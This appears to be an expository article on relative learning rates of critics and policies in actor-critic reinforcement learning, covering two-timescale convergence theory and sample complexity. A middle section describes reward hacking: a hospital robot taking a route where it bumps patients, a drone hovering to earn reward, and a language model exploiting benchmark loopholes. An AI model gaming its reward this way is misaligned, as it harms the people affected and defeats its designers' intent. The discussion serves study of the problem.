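# Relative learning rates for value estimates and policy improvement in safe agents

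## Actors, critics, reward models and the speed of learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The field developed in games and robotics, and in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) now call it a cornerstone of how companies fine-tune large language models. Many of these agents have two parts that learn at the same time. One part chooses actions, and the other predicts how well those actions will turn out. The first part uses these predictions to improve its choices. Designers choose how fast each part learns, which affects whether learning works at all and may affect whether the agent ends up doing what people wanted.

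### A delivery robot with two learning parts

A robot carries parcels from a hospital's mail room to a ward. At each step, its location is its state, and what it does, such as turning left or calling a lift, is its action. It picks the action using its policy, or actor, which is a rule π(a|s) that gives every action a probability in every state. The robot gets a reward of 1 when it hands over the parcel and 0 at every other step.

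The return is the sum of all rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) shows that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. For the robot, this discount slightly favors the shorter route.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its present policy. The robot has no direct access to that number and has to learn it. The learned prediction is the value estimate, or critic. A simple way to train it, temporal-difference learning, corrects each prediction by the one that comes after it:

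V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next state and η is the step size (or learning rate), which sets how far one update moves a component. Suppose the critic values the corridor at 0.60 and the lift lobby at 0.80, and the robot rolls from the corridor to the lobby without collecting a reward. The term in brackets is then 0.99 × 0.80 − 0.60, or about 0.19. The corridor's estimate rises to 0.62 with a step size of 0.1 and to 0.70 with a step size of 0.5.

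The policy learns from the same 0.19, which estimates the action's advantage: how much better the action turned out than the critic expected from that state. An actor-critic method makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. In each round of training, the robot makes some trips, the method uses the critic's predictions to compute advantages from the log of those trips, the policy shifts towards the actions that did better than expected, and the critic retrains to predict the returns of the changed policy.

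The policy keeps changing, so the critic's estimates lag behind it. Suppose the value of 0.80 for the lift lobby dates from when the policy took the fast lift there. The policy has since drifted to a slow lift, and the lobby is now worth 0.60. Rolling into it now gains nothing, but the outdated critic still gives the move an advantage of 0.19, so the policy learns to make it more often. Murphy therefore recommends a higher learning rate for the critic, or more updates, so that the advantages reflect the current policy. A convergence theorem supports this advice, but it requires assumptions of its own.

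Some agents have no critic. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, found that critic-free methods have become the default for language models. The best known, GRPO, samples several answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. This is practical because a program can restart a prompt any number of times, whereas a critic is typically a second full-sized language model that doubles the memory needed. An agent working in a hospital corridor cannot return to an earlier moment and try again. Even for language models, Yang and colleagues see clear benefits from a critic in long chains of reasoning, where the reward arrives late. The relative learning speed of critic and policy therefore matters most in robotics, in games and in the language-model training that still uses a critic.

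### What "faster" means

Engineers can control learning speed in several ways, and a component that is fast by one measure may be slow by another. The most obvious setting is step size. Another is the update-to-data ratio, the number of updates a component gets per step of experience. In TD3, an actor-critic algorithm for tasks such as robot control, the agent takes one step, stores it in a memory of past steps, and then runs a chosen number of updates on batches drawn from that memory. Raising that number from 1 to 20 gives the critic twenty times as many updates from the same experience. Designers can also choose how often a component learns. TD3 holds back the policy's updates until the critic has settled, and the function that supplies the reward may stay frozen for a whole training run.

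These dials all describe what goes in. What comes out, in the policy's case, is a change in behaviour, and the usual measure of it is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the old and the new probabilities:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Murphy uses bell curves to show why steps of the same size can produce different KL divergences. Suppose the robot draws its steering angle from a bell curve, and one update shifts the centre by one degree. For two bell curves of equal width, the KL divergence is the squared shift divided by twice the variance. If the standard deviation is one degree, the update moves the policy by 0.5. If it is ten degrees, the same update moves the policy by only 0.005, a hundredth as much. A policy usually becomes less random as it trains, so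 constant shifts in the parameter can change its behaviour by increasing amounts.

Equal step sizes also don't mean that the critic and the policy learn at the same speed. Suppose the hospital counts a delivery as 100 instead of 1, without changing the job. The critic's targets and errors both grow a hundredfold, so the update rule given earlier still closes the same fraction of each gap. But a plain policy update is proportional to the advantage, so it becomes a hundred times larger. GRPO avoids this by dividing by the spread of rewards in the group. When the actor and the critic share one neural network, as they often do, they may also share a step size. Their relative speed then depends on how heavily the training objective weights each part's errors.

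Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is widely used to limit how far the policy moves in one update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, take the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and clip it to a band, from 0.8 to 1.2 in their best setting. If a robot used to turn left 30% of the time at some junction, and turning left went well, the training objective gives no extra credit for raising that probability past 36%. The ratio can still leave the band, because clipping only removes the incentive to push it further. In the one case they plotted, the first update on a hopping robot, the policy moved by a KL divergence of about 0.02. Clipping lets engineers make several passes over the same batch of experience without wrecking the policy. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1,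 clipping averaged 0.82. Training with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, largely because it scored very badly on one task. These scores measure success under the reward as written.

### Three things called "value"

So far, the hospital robot's reward has been a fixed rule. Nobody can write such a rule for most of what people care about, so the reward has to be learned too. The word "value" then becomes confusing, because it can refer to any of three learned things.

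The critic takes the reward as given and predicts how much of it the current policy will collect. A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour, standing in for human judgement during training. Its scores are the rewards whose sum the critic predicts. The model of human values is broader than either and consists of whatever an AI system has learned about what people want. A language model can learn much of this from ordinary text, before anyone trains a reward model. A robot built on such a model might correctly answer that patients dislike being jostled, but might still jostle them if its reward contains no term for jostling.

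Reward models mostly come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the version that *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) made standard, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and PPO then trains the policy against the reward model's scores. The cycle can repeat with new outputs from the improved policy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual statistical assumption that the chance of people preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores, through an S-shaped curve. If A scores one point higher than B, the chance is 73%. Adding five points to every score changes none of these chances, so comparisons can show how far apart two scores are but not their absolute level. Liu, Shi and Sun also stress that people's choices are noisy and differ from person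 to person.

RLHF usually adds its own restraint on how much the policy changes. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives the reward as the learned score minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the current policy and the policy that training began with. This penalty restrains the policy's total distance from its starting point. PPO's clipping restrains only the movement in each update, so many small updates can still add up to a large change.

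### A perfect critic and a wrong reward

The hospital trains a reward model on video clips of the robot's early trips, all of which took a 17-step route through an empty service corridor. Staff prefer the clips that end in a delivery, so the reward model learns to give 1 for a delivery and 0 for anything else. Later the policy finds a 15-step route through a crowded waiting room, where the robot bumps into patients. No clip showed the waiting room, so the reward model does not penalize this route.

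Speeding up the critic's learning corrects errors in prediction but not errors in the reward. If this robot had a perfect critic, the critic would correctly predict a return of 0.86 for the waiting room and 0.84 for the corridor, and the robot would go through the waiting room every time. But if the staff would deduct 0.5 for bumping into patients, the waiting-room trip is worth only 0.36 to them, while the corridor trip is still worth 0.84. A less accurate critic might have missed the 0.02 difference and left the robot in the corridor.

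This is reward hacking, behaviour that raises the measured reward while lowering performance on the intended goal. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank any pair of policies in opposite orders, as happens with the hospital's two routes. They proved that, when every possible randomised policy is allowed, a pair of reward functions avoids this only if one of them is constant and so gives no guidance. They acknowledge that this standard is very strict, because it depends on whether a reversal exists, not on whether training would find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a test closer to practice, which a policy trained on the stand-in reward fails if it earns less true reward than the policy it is compared with at the outset. The robot fails this test, earning a true reward of 0.36 against 0.84 for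 the comparison policy.

The term "reward hacking" can cover faults that need quite different fixes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes among its examples a drone that hovers near its users to earn a coverage reward while its battery drains, and a policy, trained on a fixed set of old data, that picks an untried action because the critic overrates it. A better critic would fix the second fault but not the first, because the drone does earn reward by hovering.

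Language models hack rewards too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a tool-use benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a sibling tuned with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The comparison covers one model family under one test protocol, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the worry that training a policy harder against an imperfect reward also trains it to find the imperfections.

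### Two questions about speed

Whether the critic or the policy should learn faster is a question about how to learn accurately when the reward is taken as given. Both mathematics and experiments can address it.

When the reward itself is in doubt, whether slowing the policy makes an agent safer depends on what people do with the extra time. If the hospital's staff spend the extra weeks watching new clips and retraining the reward model, it may reflect the objection to the waiting room before the policy has settled on going there. If the reward model stays frozen, a slower robot may simply reach the waiting room later. Researchers speak of overoptimisation when training runs past the point at which a higher reward-model score still means better behaviour, and it is not obvious that slowing the policy moves that point.

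Slowing policy improvement limits only one source of growth in capability. A language model gets most of its general knowledge from pre-training on text and learns basic instruction-following from fine-tuning on human-written examples, both before reinforcement learning begins. Tools and search at the time of use can add more capability afterwards. If the hospital replaces the robot's underlying model with a newer one overnight, the robot may be far more capable in the morning without a single policy update, and caps on step size or KL divergence per update would not have limited the change.

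## Why convergence depends on which component learns faster

When the critic lags behind the policy, its value estimates lead to inaccurate policy updates, which in turn make the estimates more outdated. These errors can shrink or grow with each cycle, and sometimes the relative learning speed of the two components alone determines which happens.

### One rest point, stable only at some speeds

A pair of equations is enough to show this. They are an illustration with made-up numbers, not a model of a real agent. Let the number θ stand for the policy, with the best policy at θ = 0, and let w be an estimate that should equal θ. Both change continuously over time:

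dw/dt = a(θ − w)

dθ/dt = b(2θ − 3w)

The constants a and b are the two learning speeds. In the first equation, the estimate w moves toward the policy θ. In the second, the term 2θ pushes θ further from 0, and the term −3w pushes it back. The −3w term is the stronger of the two when w equals θ, but it is weaker while w lags behind θ.

Both rates of change are zero when w = θ and 2θ = 3w, which together require both numbers to be 0. The speeds don't affect this rest point, because each one simply multiplies its whole equation. They do affect whether the system comes back to rest after a disturbance. The standard test puts the coefficients in a matrix, with θ first and w second:

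| | θ | w |
|---|---|---|
| dθ/dt | 2b | −3b |
| dw/dt | a | −a |

The system returns to equilibrium if the determinant of this matrix is positive and its trace, the sum of the diagonal, is negative. The determinant is −2ab + 3ab = ab, which is positive whatever the two learning rates are. The trace is 2b − a, which is negative only if a is greater than 2b, so the estimate has to learn more than twice as fast as the policy.

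The next table follows the policy from a start at θ = 1 and w = 0, with b = 1.

| Speed ratio a/b | First three turning points of θ | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3, −26, 161 | swings grow without limit |
| 2 | 1.7, −1.7, 1.7 | swings never die out |
| 4 | 1.28, −0.21, 0.03 | settles at 0 |

When the value estimate and the policy learn at the same speed, the policy reaches 4.3 before the estimate is large enough to reverse its direction. The estimate is still high when the policy passes back through 0, so it pushes the policy to −26. When the estimate learns four times as fast as the policy, the same correction comes early enough for the policy to converge.

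If the estimate were infinitely fast, w would always equal θ, and the second equation would reduce to dθ/dt = −bθ, so θ would decay towards 0. In *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, Vidyasagar (2026) gives the general two-part test for linear systems. The fast component must settle when the slow one is held fixed, and the slow component must settle when the fast one is always at its resting value. If both conditions hold, the whole system is stable once the gap in speed is large enough. The example meets both conditions, because the two numbers that must be negative are each −1, even though it diverges at equal speeds. Vidyasagar names actor-critic methods as a case of the same kind.

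### The two updates and their step sizes

Real agents learn in separate steps and from noisy samples. Stochastic approximation, which Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced in 1951, is a way to solve an equation that one can only measure with noise: take a measurement, move a small step in the direction it suggests, and repeat with smaller and smaller steps. Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed what happens when two such procedures depend on each other and run at different speeds. With w as the fast component and θ as the slow one, the updates are:

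w(n+1) = w(n) + a(n) [h(w(n), θ(n)) + M(n+1)]

θ(n+1) = θ(n) + b(n) [g(w(n), θ(n)) + M′(n+1)]

Here n counts updates, a(n) and b(n) are the step sizes at update n, and M and M′ are noise. The functions h and g give the average direction of each update. In an actor-critic method, h is the average temporal-difference correction to the critic's parameters w under the policy θ, and g is the average change in the policy computed from the critic's current estimates.

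The step sizes have to meet three conditions:

Σ a(n) = ∞ and Σ b(n) = ∞

Σ a(n)² < ∞ and Σ b(n)² < ∞

b(n)/a(n) → 0

The first condition, that the step sizes have an infinite sum, lets each component reach its goal however far away it starts. Steps of 1, ½, ¼ and so on add up to only 2, so a component that started too far away would never get there. The second condition, that the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, makes the noise fade. Noise in each update adds variance in proportion to the square of the step, so the variance still to be added shrinks toward zero. Steps of 1/n satisfy both conditions, since 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit while 1 + ¼ + ⅑ + … stays below 1.65.

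The third condition separates the timescales by requiring the ratio of the critic's step size to the policy's to grow without bound. Fixing the critic's step size at ten times the policy's does not meet it. *Finite Sample Analysis of Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Dalal, Szörényi and colleagues, 2017) explicitly excludes this case, because a ratio that settles at a positive constant turns the pair into a single-timescale procedure. That procedure may still converge, as the example did at a fixed ratio of 4, but choosing such a ratio requires knowing the problem's threshold, which was 2 in the example. A ratio that grows without bound eventually passes any threshold, so an engineer can use one without knowing the threshold.

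The ratio of the fast step size to the slow one can take a long time to pass the threshold a problem requires. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin, 2022) lists slow steps of 1/(n+1) and fast steps of log(n+2)/(n+2) as one acceptable pair. Their ratio is roughly the natural logarithm of n, which is about 7 after a thousand updates and about 14 after a million. It passes the example's threshold of 2 within the first ten updates, but would take nearly half a billion to reach a threshold of 20.

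### The remaining assumptions and the result

*Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales* (Borkar, 2024) restates the theorem with all its assumptions. The functions h and g must be Lipschitz, meaning that their output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in their inputs. The noise must average to zero given the past, and its variance may grow no faster than the square of the parameters. Both w and θ must stay bounded.

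The other assumptions concern two differential equations. In the first, the slow component is a constant:

dw/dt = h(w, θ), with θ fixed

This must have a single rest point, which w approaches from any start. Its position depends on θ, so it has a name of its own, λ(θ), and it must also change with θ in a Lipschitz way. For a critic that keeps a separate number for each state, λ(θ) is the list of true values of the policy θ. The second equation puts this rest point in place of w:

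dθ/dt = g(λ(θ), θ)

The second equation must also have a single rest point θ* that attracts every starting point. Under these conditions, by the theorem, (w(n), θ(n)) converges to (λ(θ*), θ*) with probability 1, so the policy settles at its rest point and the critic settles at the values for that policy. In the earlier example, λ(θ) = θ and the second equation is the decay dθ/dt = −bθ.

### Standing still and already settled

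The proof depends on measuring time by adding up step sizes instead of counting updates. Suppose that late in training the estimate's step size a(n) is about 0.01 and the policy's step size b(n) is about 0.0001. Over the next 100 updates, the steps add up to 1 unit of time for the estimate w and 0.01 for the policy θ. If the fast equation is dw/dt = θ − w, w closes 63% of the gap to its rest point in that one unit. θ is nearly constant while w adjusts, which Borkar calls "quasi-static".

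Over 10,000 updates, the policy's steps add up to 1, enough to change θ meaningfully, while the estimate's steps add up to 100. A gap between w and λ(θ) that shrinks by 63% per unit of time is negligible after 100 units. On the policy's timescale, w is therefore effectively always settled at λ(θ), and Borkar calls it "quasi-equilibrated". The noise largely cancels because each unit of time contains many small, independent errors.

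The two views have to hold at once, and there is something circular about that: w settles because θ hardly moves, and θ moves correctly because w has settled. Dalal and colleagues, who study the linear case, work with the gap between the estimate and its moving target, z = w − λ(θ). Its update is:

z(n+1) = z(n) − a(n) W z(n) + a(n) M(n+1) + λ(θ(n)) − λ(θ(n+1))

W is a fixed matrix that sets how strongly the estimate corrects itself, and M is the noise in the estimate's update, as before. Each update removes a share of the gap proportional to a(n). The last two terms add to the gap because the target moves when the policy changes, and they are proportional to b(n), the size of the policy's step. The two effects balance when the gap is roughly a constant times b(n)/a(n). If that ratio goes to zero, so does the gap. The change of variable also makes the proof easier, because the rest point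 of w shifts whenever the policy changes, while the equation for the gap, dz/dt = −Wz, always has its rest point at zero.

### A faster estimate is also a noisier one

It might seem to follow that the critic should learn as fast as possible. A second illustration, again with made-up numbers, shows why it should not. An estimate w follows a target that moves by v at every step, as the value of a state does while the policy changes. Each observation equals the target plus independent noise with variance σ². The update is:

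w ← w + a (observation − w)

To keep pace with the target, the estimate also has to move by v per step on average. It moves by a times its gap to the target, so the gap, or lag, settles at v/a. The variance V of the noise in the estimate also settles at a constant value. Each update keeps a share 1 − a of the old error and adds a share a of the new noise, so V = (1 − a)²V + a²σ², which gives V = aσ²/(2 − a).

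The comparison below covers four step sizes, with v = 0.01 and σ = 1. The typical error is the square root of the sum of the squared lag and the noise variance.

| Step size a | Lag v/a | Noise variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.51 |
| 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.036 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.053 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.333 | 0.58 |

The slowest estimate is smooth but out of date. The fastest is almost fully up to date but has the largest error of the four, because it puts half its weight on the latest observation and another quarter on the one before. The best step size is about 0.07, but the error changes only slightly around that value, so 0.1 works almost as well.

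No choice of a brings the typical error below about 0.24 while the target moves at this speed. Slowing the policy so that v falls to 0.001 lowers the best step size to about 0.016 and the typical error to 0.11. The estimate then learns more slowly in absolute terms but faster relative to the policy, because its step size is about 16 times v, up from about 7 times.

This trade-off explains the step-size conditions. The policy's step size, b, sets v, so the lag is proportional to b/a, where a is the value estimate's step size. The noise variance is roughly proportional to a. To remove both errors, a must go to zero, and b must go to zero faster than a. If the step sizes are constant, some of each error never goes away.

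### Policy iteration without the waiting

The theorem covers any two coupled procedures. Its use for actors and critics comes from policy iteration, an older method that alternates between evaluation and improvement. Evaluation computes the value of every state under the current policy. Improvement then changes the policy to take the action that looks best by those values. With finitely many states and actions, each round produces a policy at least as good as the last, and since there are only finitely many ways to assign one action to each state, the process ends at the best of them.

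In the hospital robot example, the robot can take the slow lift from the lobby, worth 0.60, or the fast lift, worth 0.80. From the corridor, it can go to the lobby or take a ramp straight to the ward, worth 0.70. The first policy goes to the lobby and takes the slow lift. Evaluation puts the lobby at 0.60 and the corridor, one step earlier, at 0.59. Improvement then switches the lobby to the fast lift and the corridor to the ramp, since 0.70 is more than 0.59. The second evaluation raises the lobby to 0.80. Going there from the corridor is now worth 0.79, more than the ramp, so improvement switches the corridor back. After the third evaluation, improvement makes no further changes.

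Without the second evaluation, the robot would have stayed on the ramp, because its value estimate for the lobby would still have been based on taking the lift, which it no longer does.

Policy iteration is slow when evaluation is itself a long learning process, because the policy cannot change until evaluation finishes. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) uses this problem to motivate two timescales, since an iterative procedure that calls another as a subroutine would have to wait for it each time. *Concentration bounds for two time scale stochastic approximation* (Borkar and Pattathil, 2018) describes the two-timescale scheme as an imitation of such nested loops. Both loops run at once, each taking one small step per round, and the difference in step size replaces the waiting. The critic takes the larger steps, so its evaluation is always nearly finished while the actor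 improves the policy.

Bhatnagar and colleagues offer a second interpretation from game theory, as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The actor leads by changing the policy slowly, and the critic responds quickly, so each policy change can take the critic's response into account. They note a practical benefit of this order, which is that learning the values of a nearly constant policy is essentially a linear problem, and simple linear critics solve such problems reliably. They also show that putting the policy on the faster timescale gives a legitimate algorithm of a different kind. The theorem therefore requires a clear difference in speed, but either component can be the faster one. When the critic is faster, the result is policy iteration.

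### From the general theorem to actors and critics

Applying the theorem to an actual algorithm requires checking its assumptions. *The actor-critic algorithm as multi-time-scale stochastic approximation* (Borkar and Konda, 1997) began this work, and *Actor-critic--type learning algorithms for markov decision processes* (Konda and Borkar, 1999) formulated and analysed several variants, including ones in which different parts update at different times. This early theory covered lookup tables, where the critic stores one number per state and the policy stores one for each action in each state. Updating one state's entries leaves the other states' entries unchanged, so Bhatnagar and colleagues, who also work with lookup tables, require that every state keep appearing in at least some fixed share of the updates. If a robot stops visiting the waiting room, it stops correcting its estimate for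 that room, however large its step size.

Tables are hopeless for a hospital with millions of distinguishable situations. Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, proved convergence for critics that estimate value as a weighted sum of features. Their agents minimise average cost per step, which is the same problem with the sign reversed. They start from a formula for the slope of the average cost with respect to the policy's parameters:

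slope = Σ η(s, a) Q(s, a) ψ(s, a)

Here a is an action. The weight η(s, a) is how often the agent takes that action in state s, Q(s, a) is the expected excess cost that follows, and ψ(s, a) measures how the logarithm of the action's probability changes with the policy's parameters. There is one ψ function for each policy parameter. The slope depends on Q only through its overlap with these functions, so the critic doesn't have to learn all of Q. If the robot's policy has 20 parameters, a critic with 20 parameters can be enough, however many states the hospital has.

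Whenever the policy changes, so do the ψ functions, the critic's features and the data the critic learns from. Konda and Tsitsiklis handle this by updating the actor more slowly than the critic. They need the sum of (b(n)/a(n))^d to be finite for some positive d, where b(n) is the policy step and a(n) is the critic step. This is a stronger condition than the ratio going to zero. The logarithmic step sizes from earlier don't meet it, because their ratio, 1/log n, shrinks so slowly that no power of it has a finite sum. Policy steps of 1/n with critic steps of 1/n^0.6 do meet it, because their ratio is 1/n^0.4, and the cube of that, 1/n^1.2, has a finite sum.

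The algorithm also multiplies the policy's step by a factor that shrinks as the critic's parameters grow, keeping the product of the factor and the parameters between fixed limits. This prevents a critic with very large estimates from changing the policy too much in one update. It also reduces the problem of the hospital that counts a delivery as 100 instead of 1, because the policy's steps no longer grow in proportion to the critic's estimates.

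Konda and Tsitsiklis prove a stronger result for the critic than for the policy. They prove, rather than assume, that the critic's parameters stay bounded, and they show that the gap between these parameters and the right ones for the current policy goes to zero even though the policy never stops changing. For the policy, they show that the lower limit of the size of the objective's slope is zero with probability 1. This means the policy repeatedly reaches points where the slope is arbitrarily close to zero, but it may move away between returns, and such a point may be only a local optimum, where no small change helps but a large one would. This guarantee holds only for a critic whose corrections reach back over whole stretches of experience between visits to one fixed state. If the critic instead reduces the credit for older steps by a factor λ at each step, the slope estimate used to update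 the policy has a bias of order 1 − λ, and the guarantee is only that the slope repeatedly falls below a chosen level if λ is close enough to 1.

These proofs also restrict the environment. In the finite case, the agent must give every action a positive probability in every state, and it must have at least some fixed chance of reaching a particular state within a fixed number of steps, whatever policies it uses. Konda and Tsitsiklis describe the general form of this second requirement as one of their most restrictive assumptions. A delivery robot that always comes back to the mail room probably meets it, but an agent that can break something irreplaceable does not, because some of its actions lead to states from which it never returns.

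### Where the guarantee stops

Researchers have since relaxed some of the original theorem's assumptions. One is that the parameters stay bounded, which is awkward because the parameters of an unstable pair grow without limit. Vidyasagar derives boundedness from the stability of the underlying equations and also allows for some bias in the measurements, but this approach works poorly when the equations have more than one solution. A robot's successive observations also depend on each other, because where it is now depends on where it was a moment ago. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves both boundedness and convergence under this kind of noise. The key step is to show that the size of the fast component never exceeds a constant times one plus the largest size the slow component has reached so far, so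 if the policy's parameters stay bounded, the critic's do too.

The assumption of a single rest point is harder to remove, and it is the one that modern agents most clearly violate. A neural network trained as a critic usually has many parameter settings at which learning could settle, so there is no single λ(θ) for the policy updates to rely on. Borkar's 2024 paper deals with this general case. The slow component then follows one of many possible paths, and in the limit it ends up in a set of states that solutions of the limiting equations never leave. This set can be a single point or a cycle. Borkar describes predicting which behaviour the noise will produce as a problem that is still open. For deep reinforcement learning, the theorem gives good reason to expect that a clear difference in speed helps, but it doesn't prove that any given training run will converge.

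Even when every assumption holds, the theorem establishes where the policy converges but does not constrain the path it takes. In the two-equation example, the policy at a ratio of 4 first moves away from its rest point, from 1 to 1.28, before it turns back. If training began at a ratio of 1 and the ratio rose to 4 only after the second swing, the policy would still converge to 0, but only after reaching −26. In a simulator, this uses some computing time. On a ward, the robot's actions at −26 would affect real people, and later convergence would not undo those effects. Results on the rate of convergence limit how long the error can stay large, but a bound on the distance between θ and θ* does not limit what the agent may do in the meantime.

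The theorem also takes the reward as given, since the reward enters only through h and g. If the reward has no penalty for bumping into patients, θ* gives a policy that takes the robot through the waiting room, and a proof of convergence shows that the robot will learn that policy.

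## How much separation is needed, and what happens when the order is reversed

The original two-timescale theorem assumes that the critic's speed advantage over the policy grows without limit. In *A Small-Gain Analysis of Single Timescale Actor Critic*, Olshevsky and Gharesifard (2022) remark that they know of nobody who makes the policy's steps shrink faster than the critic's, and that practitioners almost always give both small, fixed step sizes. This practice may still be sound, because the theorem shows only that a growing advantage is enough. To find out how much separation learning needs, researchers have calculated how much experience each arrangement takes to reach a given accuracy.

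### What a growing gap costs

The sample complexity of a method describes how many more steps of experience it needs as the permitted error ε shrinks. Halving the error takes 4 times as much experience if the number of steps is proportional to ε^−2, and about 5.7 times as much if it is proportional to ε^−2.5. These formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so they are better for comparing trends than for predicting the length of a particular run.

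Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods*, gave the first such result for the classic algorithm, in which the policy and a linear critic each take one update per step along a single path of experience. After t updates the policy's step size is proportional to t^−σ and the critic's to t^−ν, with σ larger than ν. Apart from an error that the critic's features cannot remove, the squared slope of the average reward is at most a constant times

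1/t^(1−σ) + 1/t^ν + 1/t^(2(σ−ν))

The term 1/t^(1−σ) arises because the policy has not finished improving, and larger policy steps would reduce it. Noise in the critic contributes 1/t^ν, and the critic's lag behind the changing policy contributes 1/t^(2(σ−ν)). The trade-off is the same as in the earlier illustration of an estimate following a moving target.

The term that shrinks most slowly determines how fast the whole bound shrinks, so the best choice makes all the exponents equal, which gives σ = 3/5 and ν = 2/5. The bound then shrinks like t^(−2/5), and the squared slope falls below ε after about ε^(−2.5) steps. The ratio of the critic's learning rate to the actor's grows like t^(1/5), which is about 4 after a thousand updates and 16 after a million.

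The guarantee covers the best policy seen during the run, which may not be the last. The original theorem, which guarantees convergence with probability 1, doesn't apply to the settings that give the best rate. It requires the squares of the critic's step sizes to have a finite sum, but with these settings the squares shrink as t^−4/5, so their sum is infinite.

Hong, Wai and colleagues (2022), in *A Two-Timescale Stochastic Algorithm Framework for Bilevel Optimization*, found the same trade-off outside reinforcement learning. A bilevel problem has an outer variable x and an inner variable y, and the best y depends on x. In an actor-critic method, x is the policy and y is the critic. They assume that the inner problem is strongly convex, meaning that its error surface is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. If the outer problem is also strongly convex, the squared distance from the solution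 shrinks like K^−2/3 after K updates, which corresponds to ε^−1.5 samples. If the outer problem may have several local minima, the best step sizes are K^−3/5 and K^−2/5, the same exponents that Wu and colleagues found, and the rate is again K^−2/5. Hong and colleagues also applied their framework to a version of PPO and proved that its expected reward approaches the best possible at a rate of K^−1/4, or ε^−4 samples.

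Olshevsky and Gharesifard explain where the extra half in Wu and colleagues' exponent comes from. In gradient ascent with noisy gradients, steps of size 1/T^u over a run of length T give an error that shrinks like the slower of T^−u and T^−(1−u). The best choice, u = 1/2, requires ε^−2 samples. Slowing the policy to u = 3/5 so that the critic can catch up reduces the rate to T^(−2/5), which requires ε^−2.5 samples. If the critic could keep up without this slowdown, the policy could use u = 1/2.

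### Updating both at the same pace

*Single-Timescale Actor-Critic Provably Finds Globally Optimal Policy* (Fu, Yang and Wang, 2020) analyses a method that updates the policy before the critic's estimates have converged. Each round consists of one PPO-style policy update and one critic update, which replaces every estimate with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The policy updates are always biased because the critic's estimates lag behind the current policy.

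The discount factor γ limits this bias. With a fixed policy, each critic update multiplies the critic's error by at most γ. If a policy change adds an error s in every round, the error settles at s/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 when γ = 0.99 and s = 0.001. Fu and colleagues call the combined progress of critic and policy "double contraction". They proved that after K rounds the average shortfall from the best possible policy is proportional to K^−1/2. A method with perfect values at every round has a bound of the same order, so an unfinished critic increases the number of rounds needed by at most a constant factor.

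The result supports equal speeds less than the title suggests, for two reasons. First, each critic update is a regression on a fresh batch of about ε^−2 samples, and the method needs about ε^−2 rounds, for a total of ε^−4 samples. Reusing one fixed dataset in every round reduces the total to ε^−2. Second, the policy update carries a KL penalty with weight √K, so each policy update in a run of a million rounds is about a tenth as large as in a run of 10,000, while the critic removes the same share of its error per round. The ratio is fixed within a run, but higher accuracy requires a critic that is faster relative to the policy.

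Olshevsky and Gharesifard removed this dependence. Their critic takes steps of 1/√t and their policy takes steps of c/√t, where c is a constant that depends on the problem, so the ratio stays at 1/c throughout the run. They proved that the squared slope, averaged over the second half of the run, falls below ε after about ε^−2 samples.

### The small-gain argument

The proof adapts the small-gain theorem, a tool for showing that a feedback loop is stable. Let G be the policy's average squared slope and D the critic's average squared error. A simplified version of the argument starts from two bounds:

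G ≤ A + pD

D ≤ B + qG

A and B are errors that fade as training goes on. The gain p measures how strongly critic errors harm the policy, and the gain q measures how strongly a policy that is still improving disturbs the critic. Substituting one bound into the other gives

G ≤ (A + pB)/(1 − pq), if pq is less than 1

Each trip round the loop multiplies an error by pq. If pq is less than 1, the error keeps shrinking and the total stays finite. With p = 2 and q = 0.1, the loop raises the bound by a factor of 1.25. With q = 0.4 the factor is 5, and with q = 0.6 there is no bound, because pq is then above 1. Choosing a smaller c makes the policy move less per step, which lowers q. A fixed ratio is therefore enough as long as pq stays below 1.

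The actual proof is harder because the gains are not constant. A policy can be at a point where the true slope is zero and still move far if the critic's estimates are wrong there. The disturbance to the critic therefore depends on the critic's error as well as the slope, so Olshevsky and Gharesifard needed a nonlinear version of the theorem.

An engineer has to know the problem well enough to choose the constant c, which was not necessary with the growing ratio. A very small c also slows the policy's learning by a large constant factor that does not appear in the exponent, so a two-timescale method with a worse exponent could still need less experience to reach a modest accuracy.

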